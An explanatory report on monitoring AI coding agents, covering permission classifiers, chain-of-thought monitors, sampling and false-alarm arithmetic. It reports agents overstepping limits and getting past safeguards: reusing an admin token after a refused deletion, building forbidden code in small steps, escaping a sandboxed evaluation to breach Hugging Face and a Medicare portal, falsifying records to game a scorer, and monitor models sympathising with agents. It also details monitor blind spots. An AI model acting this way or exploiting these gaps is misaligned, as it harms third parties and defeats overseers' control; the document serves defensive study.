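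In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

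The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to 9 misses in only 52 cases. The classifier's true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). The 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52. Anthropic doesn't explain this, though averaging over several runs could produce such a figure.

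All 52 actions that Anthropic found had also already attracted someone's attention, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect as well. The miss rate on data leaks, roughly 4% to 7%, is statistically firmer, but Anthropic generated those leaks for the test.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Auto mode's classifier is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens every case and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. Two short formulas describe the resulting savings and losses.

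Let *c1* be the cost of the first check, *c2* the cost of the second, and *e* the share of actions that the first check escalates. Every action incurs the first cost, and only the escalated share incurs the second:

*average cost per action = c1 + e · c2*

On ordinary work, *e* in auto mode is about 8.5%, because nearly all the actions are harmless and the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of either stage. If the yes-or-no answer costs 1 unit and the written reasoning costs 10, the cascade costs 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for reasoning about every action.

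The second formula concerns recall. The cascade blocks a violation only if both stages flag it. Let *r1* be the share of violations that the first stage flags, and *r2* the share of those escalated violations that the second stage also flags:

*overall recall = r1 · r2*

For the overeager actions, *r1* is 93.4% and the overall recall is 83%, so *r2* is 0.83 ÷ 0.934, or about 89%. For the data leaks, the same calculation gives about 96%. False positive rates multiply in the same way, so the second stage upholds 0.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 5%, of the first stage's false alarms and clears the other 95%. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

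*r2* has to be measured on the escalated cases. If two monitors each catch 90% of violations when tested separately, a cascade of the two could catch anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap. It catches 81% if their misses are unrelated.

The formula also explains why Anthropic set the first stage to flag actions so readily. The second stage can't catch a violation that the first stage lets through, while a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing.

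### Probes and Constitutional Classifiers++

If the first check took almost no compute, a cascade could run it on everything. Anthropic comes close to this in another system, Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026. The system screens conversations for dangerous content, chiefly help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It doesn't assess agents' actions, so it wouldn't check whether anyone had authorised the deletion of a branch.

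The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Researchers train the probe on harmful and harmless conversations, and in doing so find a weight for each activation. For each token, or fragment of a word, the probe then computes

*score = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, used as an estimate of the probability that the conversation is harmful.

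The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes to write its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

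If the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final decision gives the probe's and classifier's scores nearly equal weight. Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The paper's figures fit the cost formula well. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The probe costs close to nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cost, which also matches the paper.

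Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first generation added 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers ran the new system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

The low flag rate doesn't seem to have come from weaker detection. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt.

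It is less clear that a probe could do the same for agents' actions. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but deleting a branch is a violation only if the user hadn't authorised it. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether activations reveal if an action was authorised. A company also can't put a probe on another company's model unless it has access to the activations.

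### A sandbox in place of the first stage

OpenAI uses a different lightweight filter for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Actions inside the sandbox run freely. If an action would go outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses it based on the user's intent, the security rules and the action's likely effect.

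*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way forward in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. In the cost formula, *e* is therefore 7.2%, and the first stage needs no model.

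The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a test that used invented cases, as did Anthropic's test for data leaks. The figure covers only actions that reach the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, shows how much this kind of gap can matter. In the test, auto mode let through 81% of unsafe actions, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported.

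The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they seemed to cover and how high the stakes were. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. For example, if a user asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

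Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then carried out the requests in isolated test environments. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Another Claude model compared each action with the rule, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
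| File edits in the project, unchecked | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 |

The tiers act as the first stage of a cascade, so the recall formula applies to them too. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 91 (64%) reached the classifier, which blocked 27 of those 91 (30%). Multiplying the two shares gives an overall recall of 19%, which is why the miss rate is 81%.

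The unchecked edits arose when agents couldn't find the usual program for cancelling a job or removing a file. They often opened the project file that listed the jobs or stored files and edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, since the agents were using the most convenient tool they had. The test counted such an edit as cancelling the job or removing the file. On many real systems, editing the list wouldn't cancel a job. But some teams control their servers through project files, and there an unchecked edit could do real damage.

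Edits explain only part of the difference, because the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of tasks and caution against comparing their figures directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while the stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, with names that differed by a letter or two. The classifier needed ownership information to tell them apart, but that information was usually in the tool results that Anthropic removes.

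The classifier seemed to react more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 78% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for some of that difference. When the stakes were higher, its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

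Branch clean-up is the most informative of the four tasks because the agents used ordinary commands that the classifier checked. Anthropic's article gives deleting old branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode would block. In the stress test, the classifier missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions on this task. It tended to flag commands that deleted several branches from the server at once, but rarely flagged commands that targeted a single branch belonging to someone else.

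The 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use, because the tasks were artificial, the researchers ran each request once with one model, and 78 of the 115 misses involved removing stored files. But it is probably a better guide than the 17% for work in which similar items belong to different people. In these tests, auto mode brought only a small benefit: the agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

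Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the stress test in public, and its August announcement doesn't mention it.

### Giving the classifier more context

Another outside evaluation found the same weakness. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested auto mode on 1,435 tool calls, of which it approved 1,428. It refused seven, six of them correctly, and those six involved openly dangerous commands. According to the paper, auto mode judges whether an action is risky in itself and doesn't track what the user's earlier consent covered. For example, it approved one deletion because deleting a local file counted as a routine operation. The paper proposes a rival system that does track consent, so its authors had an interest in finding this gap, but their explanation agrees with Anthropic's own account of auto mode's misses.

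Anthropic reports that it has since changed the classifier. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. Under the new rules, it should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. For those actions, it no longer has to judge whether the user consented, the step where it had most often made mistakes.

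Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks before the change and 7% after. These attacks were more malicious than an overeager agent's mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier has become better at telling one person's branch from another's.

Even a check with full knowledge of the project and the user's wishes may fail if a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Neither effect could be seen in the text of the commands.

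The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report contained enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then completed the task safely. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the approver allowed. Trial runs suit files and databases, which software can copy, but they would be of little use for a message to a stranger, because its effect depends on what the stranger does next.

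## Review of whole sessions after they end

When the coding agent tried to delete payments-retry, the server refused, and the agent searched configuration files for an administrator's token and used it to try again. Each of these later steps looks innocent on its own, because agents routinely open configuration files and a deletion with a valid token looks like any other. A reviewer who reads the whole session sees the refusal, the search and the second attempt in sequence, which is much harder to excuse.

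The reader also sees the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The agent wrote that the branch was old. If it had also written that the token would get it past the protection, the same sixteen actions would look like a knowing violation, and the deployer would need to do more than write clearer instructions. Reading the whole session can also reveal harm that builds up over steps that are each too small to block, as in Muse's keyboard sale.

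The drawback is that the branch is already gone when the review begins. A colleague with a recent copy could perhaps restore it that afternoon, but less easily a month later, so the chance of recovering it depends largely on how soon somebody reads the session.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviewed the coding agents that its own staff used. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach company systems, read the code behind the safeguards and sometimes try to change it. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it read the instructions, the agent's messages and chain of thought, every tool call and every result. It assigned the session a category and a severity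 level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for auto mode, whose classifier sees neither the agent's explanations nor the tool results. OpenAI's monitor would have seen both the server's refusal to delete payments-retry and the agent's excuse.

In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked the agent. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The review is light for staff because it never interrupts their work and other people read only a tiny share of their sessions.

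A check on single actions might have missed what happened in one of the flagged sessions. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several workarounds. It disguised suspicious content and built a forbidden piece of code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged these attempts. Rewording the instructions made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

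The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from internal coding agents. The rest came mainly from setups that staff had customised or ran on their own machines. This uncovered traffic is probably not typical, since someone who builds an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work.

### The debate over the monitor

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others that nobody had reported. Commenters in an online discussion of the system called this a low bar. Like Anthropic's test on overeager actions, the comparison covers only problems that people noticed. Also, at 95% confidence, a monitor that catches all of *n* known cases could be missing up to about 3/*n* of similar ones, or 10% for 30 reports and 1% for 300.

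The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system replied that a model would first have to think up an attack that evades the monitor. Current models reason in readable text and seem to have little control over it, so the monitor should catch them while they are still planning. This answer is reasonable as long as the reasoning stays readable, which may not be true of newer models. The researcher also called testing the monitor against deliberate evasion a high priority. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how many violations the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor made no mistakes in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company notes that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

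Other commenters asked why anyone would trust a model to report on other models, since a scheming GPT-5.4 could choose not to report what it saw. The researcher agreed that collusion was a real concern and said that several monitors, including some older models, read each session. The researcher still preferred the most powerful models as monitors for now, partly because the misconduct seen so far came from an obsession with finishing the task, which gives an agent no obvious reason to shield another agent.

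People who read a full session may still disagree about what the agent intended. In one case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began urging its supposed user to run a destructive command. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. One commenter thought the model was really trying to make the questions stop, but a researcher replied that the command would not have stopped them.

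### Finding violations nobody has defined

A monitor usually looks for kinds of misconduct that somebody has described to it, and it can miss others. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Hodoscope*. Some coding agents working on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, had looked through a project's history and copied the official solution. When the researchers showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action a routine step of an investigation. It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report of the problem.

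Their tool, Hodoscope, doesn't judge actions at all. It compares groups of sessions, such as those of different models on the same tasks, and shows a person what one group does unusually often. A language model first summarises each action without the details of the project, so that two agents searching for a function in different programs receive similar summaries. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the software uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. For every point on the map it then calculates

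*difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions*

Suppose that 2% of one model's actions fall in a small area where the other models have almost none. The tool colours that area red, and a reviewer can click on a few points there to read the original commands. The tool can also suggest a reading order. It prioritises actions that are in distinctive areas and far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many near-copies.

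Zhong and colleagues measure the benefit by the number of actions a reviewer reads, in the suggested order, up to and including the first confirmed misbehaviour:

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, one model compared with others | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
| ImpossibleBench, unsolvable tasks compared with ordinary ones | 4 | 91 | 23 times |
| SWE-bench, one model compared with four others | 3 | 29 | 10 times |

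The problem found in Commit0 was previously unknown. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its makers have removed, but that code was still in the project's history, and at least five models had benefited from this. After the maintainers fixed the problem, one of those models, MiniMax-M2.5, dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%.

These numbers measure a reviewer's effort, not recall. A reviewer may find one kind of cheating in minutes and miss another entirely. The method also needs a group that behaves differently, so a fault common to every model would hardly show on the map. The misconduct in these tests was also fairly frequent. In the SWE-bench case, searches of the project's history made up 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2%, far more than OpenAI's one moderate alert in 20,000 sessions or fewer.

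Hodoscope seems most useful as a supplement to a monitor like OpenAI's. Once a person has recognised a new kind of misconduct, they can add a description of it to the monitor's instructions. On ImpossibleBench, this made weaker models acting as monitors up to 6.5 percentage points more likely to rank a random violation above a random harmless case.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left messages for one another in an internal software store, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

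OpenAI already had its chain-of-thought monitor by then, but used it mainly on staff coding agents, and these were research runs. The 99.9% coverage announced in March counted only coding traffic, so it didn't show how much research activity was monitored. The alerts came from ordinary security and system monitoring, which can detect strange network traffic but not an agent's reasons for it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after the break-in |
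|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | About 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | After the software store fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it; tests resume on 7 July | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | 5 after |
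| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 after |

Detection therefore took nine days, if it is measured from the break-in to learning who did it. But OpenAI's staff had noticed related misconduct more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both focus on these early signals. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, so faster software alone would not have been enough.

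The events of 19 July show the same thing over several hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets that OpenAI kept in a storage service, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

### What the records showed afterwards

OpenAI let outsiders read the sessions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

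The agents had written down what they were doing. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified results, mostly obvious tests of the technique, in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. If the outside investigators are right, hash chaining would not have exposed the false results, because they were already false when they were recorded.

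Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose session it was reading. In one session, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first had been too severe, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

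This gives some support to the objection to letting a model monitor its own kind, though Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which Sol lied. They were not confident, however, that they would have detected deliberate deception. The error they describe is closer to the one Anthropic feared when it hid the agent's explanations from its classifier, and a model from another company might make it too.

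Küsters draws a harsher conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection because being able to detect misconduct in one session is different from raising a useful alert across millions. The distinction is sound, and the neglected alert of 27 June supports it. But the July attack is weak evidence against the monitoring, which was hardly in use on these runs. OpenAI claims that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, because METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. OpenAI also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened.

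### The Medicare portal

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its older records for similar conduct and found a case that no alert had revealed. An agent researching public spending on medicine had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates this to 18 June, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The portal had refused to give the agent certain information, and the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

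Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November allow a fairly exact chronology, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in local time:

| Step | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
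| The agency's staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |

For most of the first 54 days, the evidence was in OpenAI's records, but nobody had looked for it. Once OpenAI knew, it took another 29 days to tell the agency, a delay that a better monitor would not have shortened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted its initial responses "fell short". Services Australia began investigating only after its staff found the email, whereas Hugging Face noticed its intruders itself. An average time to detection leaves out incidents that nobody ever finds, so it tends to make detection look faster than it is.

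The search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, which was possible because OpenAI had kept the records. Reading each session soon after it ended would have required a lot of computing, but it might have revealed the Medicare case in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

### From review towards intervention

Reviewing a session only after it ends is of little use when the session runs for days. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long tasks that can pause the agent while it works. The user then reviews the case and decides whether the agent may continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which a model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged all the missed cases to be of low severity, but in one of them an agent tried and failed to enter other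 employees' computing environments without good reason, which another company might have rated as more severe. The test also can't show how the monitor handles new kinds of failure, because it replayed only known ones.

The changes after the Hugging Face attack go further. OpenAI's report describes chain-of-thought monitoring of staff coding agents and of training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. The monitor looks for behavior such as deception, data leaks, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. At any hour, the most serious alerts page someone who can end the run. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

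The rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and decided that the test could go on. Under the new rule, they should stop a test if they are uncertain. On 19 July, even if notification and assessment had taken a full hour, the pause would have come at about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule also makes every false alarm more disruptive, because it can halt legitimate research.

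OpenAI says it aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. That would include research runs like the one that reached the Medicare portal. OpenAI promised significantly more computing power for this, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company now watches more closely which tools its agents use. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what share of these workloads the monitor covers, and the 99.9% figure from March still refers only to coding agents.

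## How detection depends on sampling, false alarms and rare violations

OpenAI's monitor checks nearly every session of its staff's coding agents, which takes a lot of computing power. A deployer with less computing power to spare might check a random sample instead. The share of sessions it needs to check depends mainly on how often a violation repeats.

### The chance of catching a violation in a sample

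Suppose a monitor checks a share *s* of all actions and has recall *r*. It catches a particular violation only if the sample includes that action and the monitor then recognises the problem, which has probability *s · r*. The violation escapes with probability 1 − *s · r*. If an agent commits *k* violations, and each escapes or not independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. So

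*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s · r)ᵏ*

The table uses a recall of 83%, the figure Anthropic measured for auto mode on overeager actions.

| Number of violations | Chance of catching at least one with a 1% sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | Impossible, since checking everything gives only 83% |
| 10 | 8% | 31% |
| 100 | 57% | 3.6% |
| 360 | 95% | 1% |
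| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Sampling can catch violations that repeat, but it will probably miss a grave one that happens only once. An agent that sends a customer's details to the wrong address every hour commits 360 violations in 15 days, so a 1% sample would very probably include at least one of them. The agent that deleted payments-retry did so once, and the same sample would miss that deletion more than 99 times out of 100.

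Even when violations are repeated, a small sample does little to protect the people affected early on. With a 1% sample, the first detection comes on average at about the 120th violation. The deployer can then correct the agent's instructions, but about 120 customers' details have already been sent to the wrong place.

Detection also depends on whether the deployer samples single actions or whole sessions. If an agent commits 100 violations in one session, a 1% sample of sessions includes either all of them or none, so the chance of detection is at most 1%. A 1% sample of single actions would raise that chance to 57%, but the monitor would lack the context of the session.

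Network security teams have sampled traffic for years. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of logging one in every 1,000 packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. At that rate, by the formula above, even a monitor with perfect recall needs about 3,000 suspicious packets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who probes a whole network might send that many, but a single harmful command could fit into one packet, which would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being logged.

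### False alarms when violations are rare

Checking every action solves the sampling problem but produces many more false alarms. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of checked actions that are violations, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

*precision = r · b ÷ (r · b + f · (1 − b))*

Take a service that checks a million actions a day, with auto mode's recall of 83% and false-positive rate of 0.4%:

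| | One action in 10,000 is dangerous | One action in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 83 | About 8 |
| Missed | 17 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.2% |

Most flags are false alarms because the 0.4% false-positive rate applies to nearly a million harmless actions, while the recall applies to only 100 dangerous ones. For half of the flags to be correct at the higher base rate, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about one in 12,000, which is 48 times lower. Better recall would hardly help. In a later test, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, and using that figure as the recall raises precision only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

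The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that detects intruders in computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If the software detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would then stop caring about the alarms. He assumed these figures and did not test how staff would react. He also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would increase the number of records more quickly than the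 number of intrusions. The same could happen with AI agents if their actions increase faster than their violations.

The base rates in the table are also assumptions. A deployer can't know the true rate exactly, because it would have to find the violations that its monitor missed. But Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions suggests a ceiling. The classifier flagged about 0.4% of them. Even if every flag were correct, at 83% recall about 0.5% of the actions, or one in 200, would have been violations.

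Some benchmarks assume that violations are much more common. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a monitor and measured 95.4% recall and 5.6% false positives. Violations made up 8.1% of its test set, which gives a precision of 60%. The paper presents this as the result at a realistic base rate, but at one violation in 10,000, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.2%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee an agent's misconduct from the start of a session, assumes a rate of 8%. Even at that rate, none of the models it evaluated achieved both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of at least 70%. The rate per session should be higher than the rate per action, since a session contains many actions. But OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert in at most about one session in 20,000, which is far below 8%.

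Base rates also matter when interpreting customer reports. Anthropic notes that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include an action that auto mode blocked, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. If the 0.4% false-alarm rate holds there, false alarms alone would produce that 10% in sessions with about 26 checked actions each. The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped.

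### What reaches human reviewers

In auto mode, the agent usually just has to try again after a false alarm, so 4,000 a day would trouble few users. If people had to read the flags, the 4,083 a day in the example would take 340 hours at five minutes each, or 43 people working eight-hour days. They would read for about four hours for each real violation they found, or 40 hours if the rate were one violation in 100,000.

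The best evidence on how people cope with such a load comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts from one real centre. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Some of the others recorded failed attempts, which a company may still want to know about. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too much on the scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows this can hide among the alerts that nobody opens.

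Rarity also seems to make people worse at detection. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier work in which people recognised fewer malicious emails as these became rarer. It also describes an experiment in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% real threats and another on alarms that were 12% real threats. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on fewer threats found fewer of the real ones and raised more false alarms. A reviewer who has seen almost nothing but false alarms for months may therefore do badly when hundreds of agents misbehave at once, as they did in July.

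Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, twelve security staff judged 83% of alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. (The match with auto mode's recall is a coincidence.) If reviewers in the example were right 83% of the time about both real and false alarms, they would confirm 69 of the 83 violations and about 680 harmless actions, so only about 9% of the confirmed cases would be real.

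Srikumar and Nguyen cite a different figure for the strain on analysts, saying that 71% experience burnout. This probably comes from a poll of 468 analysts by Tines, which sells security automation. Dark Reading reported the poll in *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout*. Tines' chief executive, Hinchy, gives 63% for a later survey of 900 people in *How to tackle burnout at the source in the security operations center* (2024). Tines has an interest in these results, and burnout is only indirect evidence that analysts miss attacks.

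Better rules can reduce the work that alerts create. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules for detecting network attacks create much more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that match very general signs of an attack also add work, although people believe they improve coverage. A quicker fix is to add an exclusion, which tells the software to ignore a pattern from then on. But exclusions accumulate and persist, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports, and an old one could hide a new violation.

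### Checking by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen, like Chan and colleagues, recommend watching agents more closely where the stakes are higher. This can catch many more violations with the same number of checks. Suppose a deployer can check 20,000 of the million actions its agents take each day, and that 80 of the day's 100 violations occur among the 1% of actions that are deletions, payments or uses of credentials.

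| | Random 2% sample | All high-risk actions and about 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations caught, out of 100 | About 2 | About 67 |
| False alarms | About 80 | About 80 |
| Precision | 2% | 46% |

The real gain would probably be smaller because harmless deletions look more like violations than harmless searches do. Auto mode raised false alarms far more often in Ji and colleagues' stress test than in ordinary use.

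The high-risk group may also be growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents change files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which covers 177,000 tools but tracks downloads rather than use, so action tools' share of actual use could be quite different.

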